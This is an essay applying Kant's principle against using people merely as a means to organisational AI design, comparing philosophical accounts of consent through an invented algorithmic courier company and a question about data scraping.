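# Kant's ban on using people merely as a means, applied to how organisations design AI

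## Kant's duty ethics and the problem of applying it to an organisation

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher whose moral theory is the best-known form of duty ethics, or deontology, the view that people must do some things and must not do others, whatever the consequences. Two of his principles have had the most influence outside philosophy. The first is that people may use one another as means to their own purposes, but never merely as means. The second is that a person should act only on policies that they could will everyone to follow. Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers have turned both principles into questions for teams that build technology, including AI systems. However, Kant wrote for individuals deciding what to do, not for organisations such as companies.

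The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Treating Persons as Means* includes a case that clearly shows how Kant's ethics differs from weighing results. A surgeon could save five patients by taking the organs of one unwilling person. If only the number of lives counted, she should operate. Kantians hold that she may not, because she would be using that person merely as a means to saving the others. Kant seems to have allowed no exceptions to this ban.

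### Duty, maxims and the categorical imperative

The main source for both principles is Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant begins by distinguishing acts that merely agree with duty from acts done from duty. His example is a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child pays no more than an experienced buyer. The customers are treated honestly, but where trade is brisk, a prudent merchant does this for his own advantage, so Kant gives him no moral credit. In Kant's view, an act has moral worth only if the person does it because duty requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, his defenders give this a softer reading, in which love or friendship may accompany duty but cannot be the deciding motive.

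Still, the merchant does nothing wrong. An act can be permissible without earning moral credit, and a questionnaire for a project team can at best establish whether it is permissible. Kant thought nobody could know for certain whether an act earns moral credit. In a later work, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he doubts that people can be sure their own motives were pure in even one action.

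Kant judges whether an act is permissible by looking at its maxim, the policy a person acts on. A maxim includes what the person does, in what circumstances, and for what purpose. The same behaviour can therefore come from different maxims. One merchant's policy might be to charge everyone the same price wherever customers can easily go elsewhere, in order to keep their trade, while another's might be to charge everyone the same price in order to deal honestly with them.

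Most commands of reason about such policies are what Kant calls hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given an end they have already chosen. For example, "Keep your promises, or you will lose your credit" does not bind a person who has stopped caring about credit. A categorical imperative binds people whatever their ends are. Kant held that there is only one, the supreme principle of morality, and he stated it in several formulas.

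### The Formula of Universal Law

Under the first formula, one should act only on a maxim that one can also will as a law for everyone. Philosophers such as Onora O'Neill and John Rawls have treated this as a procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps. The first is to state the maxim, and the second is to recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts that way. The third is to check whether anyone could conceive of acting on the maxim in such a world. If so, the fourth is to check whether a rational person could will to act on it there.

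Kant's chief example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in difficulty did this, and everyone knew it, no lender would believe such a promise. The man's plan therefore fails at the third step, because it works only if a lender believes him. The failure has nothing to do with how unpleasant a world without loans would be.

A comfortable man's policy of never helping anyone passes the third step, because Kant can imagine a world without mutual help. Kant even thinks that people might fare better in it than in a world where they chatter about sympathy and cheat when they can. The policy fails at the fourth step, because the man will sometimes need help himself and cannot rationally will a law that takes away all hope of it.

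A failure at the third step shows that there is a perfect duty, which allows no exception to suit one's wishes. A failure at the fourth shows that there is an imperfect duty, which requires a person to adopt a certain end, such as other people's happiness, but leaves some latitude over how much to do for it and when. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* Kant lets one duty limit another, as love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbours in general, but he does not let people set a duty aside when it is inconvenient.

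Kant also argues that people who knowingly do wrong seldom want their maxim to become a law. They want everyone else to keep following the opposite rule while they make an exception for themselves.

### The Formula of Humanity

Kant's second formula requires everyone to use humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends for oneself and to act on principles, not the human species or kindness. Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020) that Kant can still speak simply of using a person because this capacity is inseparable from the rest of the human being, much as someone who uses one program on a computer is using the computer. Everyone is owed this treatment regardless of their conduct.

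Kant's ban allows people to use one another as means, but not merely as means. In the *Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend*, a transcript of lectures Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*, a mason serves the speaker as a means to a house and the speaker serves the mason as a means to money. Neither does anything wrong. Kant adds that a servant under contract "must also will it." The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a taxi passenger, who uses the driver for transport as a rider uses a horse. But the driver has freely taken up the work, and the passenger deals with him in a way he could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. Philosophers disagree over what turns permitted use into mere use, and in particular whether the other person must actually consent or only be able to.

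Kant ran the same four cases through both formulas, one for each kind of duty.

| Policy | Kind of duty it breaks | Under the Formula of Universal Law | Under the Formula of Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one's life to escape suffering | Perfect, to oneself | Self-love, whose function is to preserve life, would by law destroy it | The person uses himself merely as a means to a bearable condition |
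| Borrowing on a false promise | Perfect, to others | Nobody would believe such promises | The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing |
| Letting one's talents rust | Imperfect, to oneself | The world is conceivable, but a rational being wants its abilities for all sorts of purposes | Neglect leaves humanity intact but does nothing to develop it |
| Never helping others | Imperfect, to others | The world is conceivable, but everyone sometimes needs help | Nobody is harmed, but nobody's ends are furthered either |

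The argument in the third row is the weakest. Kant assumes that a rational being wills the development of all its abilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that nobody has the time or energy for that, so it can hardly be a requirement of reason.

The last two rows show why it is not enough to avoid using people merely as a means. The man who never helps anyone uses nobody, yet he still fails in his duty. So does someone who shows contempt for a person they make no use of. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* Kant explains that a person could keep to the ban and remain indifferent to everyone, whereas duty also requires making other people's ends one's own to some extent. A project that uses nobody merely as a means may therefore still fail to meet other requirements.

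Kant regarded the formulas as versions of a single law. The most straightforward reading is that they produce the same duties, in which case it should not matter which one a team applies. Some commentators doubt that the formulas match so closely.

### Dignity and price

The Formula of Humanity rests on a distinction between price and dignity. Kant holds that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while anything with dignity is above price and has no equivalent. Skill and diligence at work have a market price, but humanity, so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. A homeowner may therefore pay the going rate for a mason's labour and hire a cheaper mason next year, but the payment is only for the labour, because the mason, as a person, has no price.

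Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that Kant did not think of dignity as a very large amount of value. Values can be compared, so if each person's dignity were a value, two people's dignity could outweigh one person's. Making the value infinite would rule out trading a person for things, but not trading one person for several others. Bader borrows a remark from the philosopher Robert Nozick that if Kant had thought this way, he would have told people to minimise the total amount of using people merely as a means in the world. Instead, Kant told them not to use anyone that way.

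Bader argues that dignity is a status, which other people must respect, and not a value. If it were a value that called for respect rather than promotion, he says, it would explain the perfect duties but not the imperfect ones, which require promoting something. He argues that a single value cannot require both, because people respect what already exists and promote what does not exist yet.

That last step is open to question. Valuing a friend seems to include leaving the friend free and helping with the friend's plans, and Kant himself describes dignity as "inner worth", which fits the reading of dignity as a value. But Bader's objection to adding up persons does not depend on that step, and it matters to any firm that justifies its products by their total benefit. If he is right, gains to a thousand customers cannot justify using one worker merely as a means.

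### When the agent is an organisation

Kant addresses his ban to "you", the person acting. Kleingeld stresses that he judges an action as that person conceives it rather than as an onlooker would describe it. She imagines a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag but is actually a man who has drunk himself unconscious. An onlooker might say that the woman is using him as a seat, but in Kant's sense she is not, because he plays no part in her reasoning.

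In a company the reasoning is spread over many people. An executive sets a target for costs, a data scientist chooses what a model should optimise, an engineer writes the rule that locks people out of their accounts, and a lawyer drafts the terms of service. Possibly none of them personally holds the policy that the finished product carries out, and each could, like the festival-goer, plead innocence in good faith. Philosophers dispute whether the firm itself can hold a maxim. The organisational tests mostly avoid this dispute by having a team write the policy down and judge it, even if nobody had put it into words before.

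The homeowner and the mason can haggle, and either can walk away. An organisation that builds software sets terms in advance for thousands of people, most of whom will never speak to anyone who chose those terms. These terms resemble a law, but they are not a universal law in Kant's sense, because a rule that binds every worker in one firm is still only that firm's policy. A team that sees its users as percentages will also tend to count a rule that works for 98 per cent of them as a success. The other two per cent may only have met with an error, which is not the same as being used merely as a means, but the team cannot tell from the percentage which happened.

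Profit is the difference people mention most, but it is probably the least serious. The mason also works for money, and Kant does not object. The real difficulty is that good conduct may not last when it rests on advantage. Kant's merchant charges everyone the same price where there is plenty of trade, but Kant does not say he would do so elsewhere. Similarly, a firm that pays its workers fairly because replacing them is expensive follows a hypothetical imperative, and it loses its reason for fair pay when replacements become cheap.

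### The courier company

These differences are all present in algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor or end people's work. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The practice began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

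Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) adds that these systems can suspend workers, often without explanation or an effective way to appeal. For a related report, *Algorithms of Exploitation*, the organisation interviewed dozens of platform workers in countries including the United Kingdom, Kenya and Nepal. It campaigns for stronger protection of such workers, and dozens of interviews can show that the practices exist but not how common they are.

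The courier company is an invented firm that delivers restaurant meals and uses one AI system to run most of its daily business. When an order arrives, the system chooses a courier and offers a sum for the job, which the courier can accept or decline. It may offer two couriers different sums for the same trip. The system also suspends couriers based on their records, and suspended couriers get no work.

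Customers deal with the same system as couriers. It varies prices, so two people may pay different amounts for the same meal on the same evening, whereas Kant's merchant charges everyone the same price. The system also learns from where couriers go and which offers they refuse, and from what customers order and the price at which they decide to cook instead. The managers run it to make a profit.

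The project team has not yet decided how much to tell couriers and customers about how the system calculates its figures, whether a person will review each suspension, or whether anyone may opt out of having their data used to train the system.

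## When using a person becomes using them merely as a means

Kant did little to explain the phrase "merely as a means". Philosophers who have tried to define it usually start from a short passage in the *Groundwork* about a false promise to repay a loan. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot "himself contain the end of this action". He adds that attacks on people's freedom and property show the same wrong more clearly.

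Kant does not explain in what sense the lender "cannot" agree or share the borrower's end, and what an organisation must do depends on the answer. On some readings, it must ask people before it uses them. On others, it only has to avoid deceiving or forcing them, or to work out what they would have good reason to accept.

Each reading gives a condition for using someone merely as a means. An "if" condition identifies some cases and leaves open whether there are others. An "if and only if" condition has to settle every case, so it is more useful to a project team but easier to refute.

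### Sharing an end

On this family of accounts, an agent uses a person merely as a means if the person cannot share the end that the use directly serves. Two people share an end when both are trying to bring it about. In Kant's example of a false promise, the direct end is to get money without ever repaying it. The promise would still be false if the borrower wanted the money for cancer research and the lender also wanted a cure. Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, distinguishes three senses in which a person "cannot" share an end.

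On one reading, a person is used merely as a means when it is logically impossible for her to share the user's end. No lender can share the false promiser's end of keeping the money, because someone who hands over money wanting never to see it again is making a gift, not a loan. But suppose a man points a gun at a passer-by and demands $100, and she had been planning to give this very man $100 but does not recognise him. This is unlikely but logically possible, so the condition fails to pick out mugging, a clear case of using someone merely as a means. Loans raise a similar problem, since a lender might expect repayment while secretly hoping that the borrower will ruin her own reputation by defaulting. The philosopher Lina Papadaki replies that a real lender must want the money back as well as expect it, which may solve the problem with loans but not the one with mugging.

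Another proposed condition is that the agent's behaviour prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute to the agent's end. Kerstein's counterexample is a group of young men lost in the Rocky Mountains without water. They see a hiker who knows the way down and follow him, keeping out of sight because they are embarrassed. He gets no chance to choose whether to help them, but it is hard to believe that they wrong him. Papadaki suggests adding that the person must have a right to make the choice, which the hiker presumably lacks. But then a team would need to know what rights people have before applying the condition, and Kant's formula was supposed to help determine those rights.

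Kerstein's own proposal is that a person cannot share an agent's end when sharing it would be irrational. Kant held that anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within their power, or give up the end. So a person cannot share an agent's end if it would defeat an end of their own that they would refuse to give up, even knowing what the agent's success would bring about. A patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a doctor's end of removing his heart and lungs, unless he would give up the wedding to save the people who need them. The proposal has trouble with competition. If two players both want to be the top player of the year, each needs the other as an opponent and neither can share the other's end, so even a fair player would be using her opponent merely as a means. The natural reply is that both freely entered the competition, but that reply relies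 on their consent rather than on whether they can share each other's ends.

Kerstein also gives up Kant's absolute ban. He thinks using someone merely as a means always counts strongly against an action, but that other moral reasons can outweigh it. The usual example is using one person to save a million from nuclear war.

### What people could rationally accept

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Kant used "cannot possibly agree" in its everyday sense. People who say they cannot possibly consent to a proposal usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse, not that nobody asked them. In *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), Parfit therefore attributes to Kant the principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. By "rationally" he means in light of all the relevant facts, including facts about other people's good as well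 as their own.

Parfit's main example is an earthquake in which rescuers can save either your leg or the life of a stranger called Black. You could rationally choose your leg, because losing it would be very bad for you, or Black's life, because dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black could not rationally agree to die for the sake of your leg. Saving her is therefore the only act to which you could both rationally consent, and it seems to be what the rescuers ought to do.

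A rapist might claim that his victim could rationally have consented. To block this defence, Parfit revises the principle so that the test is whether people could rationally have given irrevocable consent in advance. People could rarely do this rationally for sex, but before anaesthetics they could for surgery, because they knew that pain would distort their judgement.

If this is also the test for using someone merely as a means, an agent does so if and only if the person could not rationally consent to the use. The footbridge case is the main objection. A train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by dropping a pedestrian off a bridge into its path. The pedestrian has strong reasons to refuse, but the five lives arguably also give him sufficient reason to agree. In that case the bystander does not use him merely as a means, even if the pedestrian objects. By the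 same argument, a surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five would not be using that patient merely as a means, even while the patient begs for his life. According to Kleingeld, Parfit took this result as a reason to reject Kant's principle. She thinks it instead counts against Parfit's reading of Kant, who never suggests that people may steal or kill whenever the victim could rationally agree.

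Kleingeld makes a related point in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), a reply to her critics. One of them, Claudia Blöser, defends a version of rational consent based on the person's moral duties. Rich misers have a duty to help people in need, so it seems that they could rationally consent to losing some of their money to the poor, and that a thief could take it over their protests. Kleingeld objects that theft would then no longer be strictly wrong.

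Parfit used "merely as a means" for something closer to an attitude, roughly that of using someone while regarding them as a mere tool whose well-being and moral claims one ignores. A gangster who would do anything to a barista if it suited him treats her merely as a means in this sense when he buys a coffee, but he does nothing wrong by paying for it. A swindler with enough scruples not to ruin his victim does not treat the victim merely as a means in this sense, whereas Kant says that making a false promise to someone does use them merely as a means.

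### Whether the person could refuse

In *The Right to Lie* (1986), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard takes literally Kant's claim that the person being used "cannot" agree. Her test is whether the person could agree, not whether they would. If you steal something that its owner was about to give you, she may not mind, but you have still used her merely as a means. To be able to agree, people must know what is going on and have some power over it. An agent therefore uses someone merely as a means if and only if the nature of the action makes it impossible for that person to agree, because the action works only if they are ignorant or powerless.

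A lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway is either making a gift or pretending to believe the borrower. She is not accepting the promise, and Korsgaard points out that pretending to do something is very different from doing it.

The standard objection to any account based on possible consent is the unconscious jogger. A passer-by finds her collapsed in a park and gives her cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and she cannot agree to it. Korsgaard can answer that nothing in the nature of a rescue rules out agreement, since the jogger just happens to be unconscious. Parfit's other case is harder to answer. You ask me whether Grey committed a murder. I know that he did, and that if you knew, you could not hide it from him and he would kill you. My lie saves your life, and it works only because you do not know that I am lying. Parfit says that you would gladly agree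 to be deceived if you could then forget having agreed, and that it would be idiotic to let you die because human memory does not work that way.

Korsgaard accepts that lying is always wrong by the standards of an ideal world, but argues that people need special principles for dealing with evil, which can permit or even require a lie. Her example is lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. The lie in Parfit's case deceives the innocent person, so her argument would have to be extended somewhat to cover it.

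Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard's condition misses some obvious wrongs. A surgeon who uses one person's organs to save five could do the same thing with that person's agreement, if the person were altruistic enough. So nothing in the nature of the action makes consent impossible, even when the victim refuses. A defender of Korsgaard might say that the action is really "taking organs from someone who cannot stop me", which does depend on the victim's powerlessness. The verdict then depends on how one describes the action, and a project team can usually find a description that suits it.

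Onora O'Neill and Thomas Hill instead hold that an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if the person cannot consent to the agent's maxim. For O'Neill, this is much the same as the maxim failing the Formula of Universal Law. She also explains that people can consent only if they can refuse, meaning that the agent would stop if they did. A repairman who lies to a customer about her refrigerator gives her no such choice, and neither does a mugger. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), illustrate coercion like the mugger's with Don Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, who makes offers that nobody can refuse.

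Kleingeld's counterexample is a man who never helps anyone. If he lets a stranger drown, she cannot agree to his maxim, but he is not using her for anything. Adding the condition that the agent must be using the person easily fixes this. Her other objection is more serious for employers. An applicant may wholeheartedly endorse a firm's maxim of offering fair terms to everyone it hires and still prefer a job elsewhere. Endorsing the maxim does not amount to agreeing to work for the firm, so the firm may not put him to work unless he takes the job.

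In *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, Samuel Kahn (2014) argues that most of the strange results attributed to the possible consent account come from misunderstanding it, and that the rest are not really strange. In one of Kerstein's cases, someone has hypnotised a taxi driver so that he cannot turn down a passenger. The passenger doesn't know this and seems to do nothing wrong, even though the driver could not refuse. Kahn replies in a later paper, *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, that Korsgaard and O'Neill focus on the agent's maxim, not on the condition of the other person, so the innocent passenger passes their test.

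### Making use depend on consent

The simplest alternative is to ask whether the person actually consented. Kleingeld shows why this is not enough with the case of a genocidal dictator who subjects her victims to dangerous medical experiments. One victim, who believes that everyone should do whatever produces the most good overall, genuinely consents because he thinks the medical benefits to humanity outweigh his own agony. The dictator did not ask for his consent and does not care about it. It would be very odd to conclude that she uses all of her victims merely as means except this one.

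Kleingeld's own account, published in 2020, therefore puts the condition on the agent. An agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if she uses them for her ends without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way for that end. On this account, the dictator uses every victim merely as a means. She would still do so if she used only volunteers because she found that funny or because they resisted less.

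Genuine consent requires a competent person who knows what end they will serve, how they will serve it, and what burdens it will place on them. Deceit and manipulation rule it out. Kleingeld connects this to Kant's definition of freedom as independence from another person's arbitrary choice. On her reading, the ban forbids one person from taking power over another and using them at will.

Kleingeld answers the case of the collapsed jogger by pointing out that Kant wrote "use" where some English translators wrote "treat". A passer-by who wants to save the jogger's life helps her and does not use her. Not everyone finds this convincing, since the rescue surely involves the jogger's body. Kleingeld later added that rescuers may presume that people who suddenly collapse want to live, unless something shows otherwise.

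She also discusses a man who roams the parks resuscitating people in order to become famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means, and his maxim is wrong, but saving her is still permissible, just as Kant's merchant is right to charge children the normal price. The presumption does not cover his pursuit of fame, so he may not post photographs of himself kneeling over her.

Kleingeld restricts the ban to people whom an agent uses. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, a reply to her account, objects that the other half of Kant's formula would then have the same restriction, and nobody would have any duty under it to help a stranger. But Kleingeld restricts only the ban, because Kant describes the other half partly in terms of promoting humanity, which does not involve using anyone.

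The agent's beliefs matter too. In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld imagines Immanuela, a researcher who takes due care to get consent but receives one signature from a test subject's identical twin. Immanuela has not used the subject merely as a means, because the twin deceived her. The same is presumably true of the hypnotised taxi driver's passenger, although Kahn thinks that Kleingeld's account implies otherwise. But ignorance is no excuse when the agent is to blame for it. A man who believes that a woman consents to sex, and ignores visible signs that she does not, uses her merely as a means.

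Kleingeld's account is still open to small, everyday counterexamples. Someone who moves so that a stranger blocks the light from her eyes uses the stranger without asking, but it is hard to see any wrong in it. The hikers who follow a stranger down the mountain also fail Kleingeld's condition.

### Whether consent is the right condition

On Melissa Fahmy's account, someone uses another person merely as a means if and only if they use that person and, in doing so, violate a duty they owe to that person. Consent therefore matters only where the duty depends on it. For example, I may take your car if you lend it to me, but slavery is impermissible even if the enslaved person agrees to it.

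This account handles the hard cases well. Nobody has a duty to ask before standing in a stranger's shade, and the rescuer breaks no duty to the jogger. The dictator wrongs her willing victim if he cannot release her from the duty not to harm people in this way. But the account cannot tell people what their duties are. They have to know that already, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry observes, the definition is only as clear as the moral notions it relies on.

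Fahmy also argues that Kleingeld's account cannot explain theft. A thief who takes a bag from a parked car may never think about its owner, so it is unclear how he uses her. Kleingeld answers that a person's property is closely tied to the person, so someone who takes my bag for his own purposes uses me, just as he would if he took my kidney. A similar question is whether using data about people means using those people.

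Kahn now rejects consent conditions of every kind. Part of his argument concerns translation. He examines twenty places where Kant uses *einstimmen*, the German verb in Kant's passage on the ban, or a related word. In most of them "consent" makes little sense, and something like "align" fits better. He also points out that Kant thought unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means, even if both consent, and that servile people may agree to almost anything. Kahn proposes to apply the ban directly, by judging what an action means in light of the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture. Consent can help explain why an action is wrong, but he does not think it is a necessary or sufficient condition.

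Kahn and Kleingeld both appeal to Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kahn finds no consent condition and Kleingeld finds many. Kahn relies on its second half, about virtue, and Kleingeld largely on the first half's discussion of contracts, loans and servants. Even if Kahn is right about Kant's ethics in general, a firm that hires people is in the kind of relationship where Kant does seem to require their agreement.

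### The 40-delivery bonus

Suppose the courier company promises a bonus to anyone who completes 40 deliveries in a week. Couriers take badly paid trips late at night to reach the target. When a courier gets to 39, the system stops offering them jobs until the week ends, without telling them why. The managers planned this so that they could get the extra work without paying the bonus.

This is Kant's false promise with labour in place of money, so it would be alarming if any account allowed it. Almost none do, but they rule it out for different reasons, and their verdicts differ when the facts change. In the second version, the company tells every courier plainly that jobs will stop after 39 deliveries. Couriers no longer work for the bonus, since they know they can't get it. The real terms are the ordinary fee and a cap of 39 trips a week, which couriers accept because there is no other work.

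| An agent uses someone merely as a means if the person... | The company hides the rule | The company discloses the rule, and couriers have no other work |
|---|---|---|
| cannot share the agent's direct end (Kerstein's version) | Yes, for couriers who would not give up the bonus | No, unless the terms defeat something they will not give up, such as paying the rent |
| could not rationally consent | Yes, unless the savings do a great deal of good | Depends on whether the alternative is no job or a job with a real bonus |
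| cannot consent to the action | Yes, because the scheme works only on couriers who do not know about it | Depends on whether having no other work makes them powerless |
| cannot consent to the maxim | Yes, because nobody can work for a bonus and accept a policy of never paying it | Probably not, because a courier who refuses will not be put to work |
| has not given the genuine consent on which the agent, on principle, makes the use depend | Yes, because couriers agreed to something else | Yes, if the company sets these terms because couriers cannot go elsewhere |
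| suffers a breach of a duty that the agent owes them | Yes, the company breaks its promise | Depends on whether the company has a duty not to exploit their need |

Under Kerstein's proposal, the verdict on the hidden rule depends on what each courier wants. A student who happens to do 39 deliveries a week and does not care about the bonus can share the company's end, so the company does not use her merely as a means, even though it lies to her just as it lies to everyone else. Korsgaard's and Kleingeld's accounts do not have this gap. Kleingeld asks what the company made its use of couriers depend on, and the answer is the same for all of them.

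On the rational consent reading, the company might try to defend itself by pointing to what it does with the money. Suppose the unpaid bonuses keep it out of bankruptcy and save several hundred jobs. A courier who knew this might have sufficient reason to give up her bonus, just as you might give up your leg to save Black's life. Most firms could not honestly make this argument, but the reading still allows it, and so leaves considerable room for weighing total benefits, which Kant's ban was meant to exclude.

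Parfit's definition might also clear the company of treating its couriers as mere tools, because the managers may care about the couriers' safety and be unwilling to cheat them out of their ordinary fees. They would then be in the same position as the swindler with scruples.

### When couriers know the rule

Once the company discloses the rule, it is no longer deceiving anyone, and the argument is about need. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a similar case, in which a rich man offers to pay for the education of a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and can refuse it without ending up worse off than she already is. If informed and voluntary consent is enough to avoid using someone merely as a means, he does not use her that way, but many people think he does.

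O'Neill's condition runs into the same difficulty in the courier case, because couriers can prevent the company from using them by turning down the work. Poverty may leave them no real choice, but their situation differs from that of people who deal with Don Corleone. He creates the danger that makes his offer impossible to refuse, whereas the company did not make its couriers poor (unless, say, it drove its competitors out of business).

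This difference probably doesn't matter much. Some philosophers have tried to limit possible consent accounts to cases where the agent caused the other person's inability to consent. But a man who assaults someone whom a third party has drugged did not cause the victim's condition. He takes advantage of it, and nobody thinks that his not having caused it excuses him. Similarly, if having no other work is a kind of powerlessness, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that somebody else is responsible for the local economy. On Korsgaard's account, the case depends entirely on whether having no other work is a kind of powerlessness, since couriers know what is going on but have very little power over it.

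Kleingeld answers more directly in her 2024 reply, where she discusses sweatshops and people who sell water at extortionate prices to those who have none. The owners and sellers know that their workers and customers have no alternative, and they set wages and prices accordingly. She argues that consent under such duress is not genuine, although she accepts that there is room for debate. So the company uses its couriers merely as means if it would not dare offer these terms to people who could leave.

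Need alone cannot make consent spurious. If it did, a firm that offered good wages in a poor town would be using its workers merely as means, and nobody could permissibly hire the people who need work most. Kleingeld's emphasis on the owners' maxims suggests instead that consent is spurious when the terms exploit the need. But consent cannot settle which terms are exploitative, so her account comes close to Fahmy's, on which the company must first work out what it owes to people who depend on it.

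### What a project team has to know

To apply any of these accounts, a team has to know its own purposes. "Motivating couriers" accurately describes a bonus that the company pays, but not the hidden rule, whose purpose is to get the motivation without paying for it. O'Neill's and Hill's condition is reliable only if the team states its maxim accurately, and a team can easily write down a more flattering one. Kerstein's condition also requires the team to know what couriers want and what they would give up, so it would have to ask them.

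The case is harder if nobody planned the rule, and the system was told to reduce costs and learned by itself to stop offering jobs at 39. Kleingeld discusses a mine owner whose chemicals poison a neighbour's well. He uses her merely as a means if he deliberately uses her land as a dump without asking, but not if he is just careless, although he still fails to treat her as an end. By the same reasoning, a team that never checked what its system did might be guilty of indifference towards couriers but not of using them merely as means. The team can no longer claim it was only indifferent once somebody notices the pattern and leaves it in place because it saves money.

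A team must also know what people were told and how they understood it. Korsgaard's condition is the easiest to apply here, because the team only has to imagine that every courier knows how the system works and can stop it, and then ask whether the scheme would still succeed. The team can see without a survey that the hidden rule would fail. Kleingeld's condition is stricter, since couriers must actually have agreed to this particular use. She leaves open whether agreeing to a general policy covers each way of applying it, which matters a great deal to a company whose couriers all accepted the same terms of service on their first day.

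The rational consent reading would require the team to know how every option affects everyone, including options it would rather not consider, such as paying the bonus. The reading does not strictly require the company to tell people anything. On Fahmy's account, the team needs a list of its duties, some of which will come from outside the project. Kahn's approach requires good judgement in addition to all of this information.

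Finally, a team has to know whether a refusal would stop it. Parfit objects to giving everyone a veto because many decisions affect several people who want different things. He is right that a courier should not be able to block every change to the app, but Kleingeld's condition gives people a veto only over the company's use of them, which is much easier to respect.

On her account it also matters why the company would stop. A team may let couriers opt out because hardly any of them do, much as the dictator might choose volunteers to save herself trouble. Asking what the team would do if half the couriers refused would show whether this is its reason.

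## Applying the test to users and to people whose data is collected

The couriers know they work for the courier company. Its customers know only that they have ordered a meal, and some of the people whose data the system learns from have never heard of the company. To decide whether the company uses any of these people merely as a means, the project team has to establish whether the company uses them at all, and then whether they genuinely agree. A passenger clearly uses a taxi driver, but it is much less clear that a company uses a stranger when it copies a restaurant review the stranger wrote ten years ago.

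### Whom a project uses

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein defines using someone as deliberately doing something to or with them for the sake of some end, while intending their presence or participation to help bring that end about. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. A runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing does not use him either, because she does nothing to or with him.

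The courier company uses its customers under this definition because it cannot sell meals without them. It also records the price at which each customer chooses to cook instead of ordering, which is another use with a different end. A customer may agree to buy dinner without agreeing to have this recorded, so the team has to ask about each use separately.

The definition is so broad that a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life counts as using the patient, which some philosophers find implausible. An app that only helped people would also count as using them. Using people is not wrong in itself, so this breadth is usually harmless. It is a problem only for accounts that require people's actual consent to every use.

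Bystanders are harder to classify. If the company's system sets such tight delivery times that couriers ride on the pavement, and one knocks down a pedestrian, the company has not used her, because her presence contributes nothing to its ends. The encyclopedia's entry draws the same conclusion about a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that people nearby will be hurt. But if the company sends a delivery robot down the same pavement to learn how pedestrians step around it, the company does use them, because their reactions serve its ends.

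The philosopher Martin Sticker, who wrote *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, thinks Kleingeld's reading would leave out people like the injured pedestrian. He therefore suggests that the ban on mere use should cover the people an agent uses, while the requirement to treat people as ends should cover everyone the agent treats in some way, though he thinks even this version has a problem.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as treating someone. The company treats the pedestrian badly by putting riders on her pavement. But if its app does not work with screen readers, and nobody on the team thought about blind customers, it is not obvious that the company has treated them in any way. A team that asks only whether it is using anyone merely as a means will miss both the pedestrian and the blind customers.

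### Whether using data means using the person

The entry leaves open whether using information derived from a person, such as their social media activity, counts as using the person. If it does, the ban applies to most of what technology companies do.

The argument that developers do not use the people whose data they collect starts from Kerstein's wording, which requires the agent to do something to or with the other person. A developer who copies a restaurant review does something to the text, not to the reviewer, who may be asleep or dead. Nozick also pointed out that we can benefit from what people have done without using them, as a runner can benefit from someone's singing.

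The case in favour can draw on Kleingeld's answer about theft, that someone who takes my bag uses me because my property is so closely tied to me. A private message or a photograph of my face seems at least as closely tied to me as a bag. However, unlike a thief, a developer who copies my review doesn't deprive me of it. The developer may have taken my control over it, but people disagree about how much control authors keep over text they have published. As with the hiker in the Rocky Mountains, the team would first have to know what rights people have.

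It helps to look at what a project does with the information afterwards. The courier company might use ten million reviews to teach its system how people describe soup. It might also notice that one customer will pay more on rainy Fridays, and raise her prices on those days. In that case it uses her, because it acts on her by means of her data, however one answers the general question about information. A model that imitates a particular novelist is an intermediate case. The entry allows that people can use others through their capacities, as a tourist uses a stranger's knowledge of the streets, and such a model does exploit the novelist's skill. But the tourist has to ask the stranger, whereas a developer can train the model without asking the novelist.

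Developers may be using an author even if the model would be much the same without her. They sometimes say that no single author matters for this reason, and that is true, but a mugger also uses the person he robs without caring which passer-by it is.

People can also object to scraping, the automatic copying of material from the internet, without settling any of this. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue that AI systems built on data scraped without the owners' consent fail to respect persons, and they want people to be able to opt out of any model. Their argument comes from Ubuntu rather than Kant. Ubuntu is an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others.

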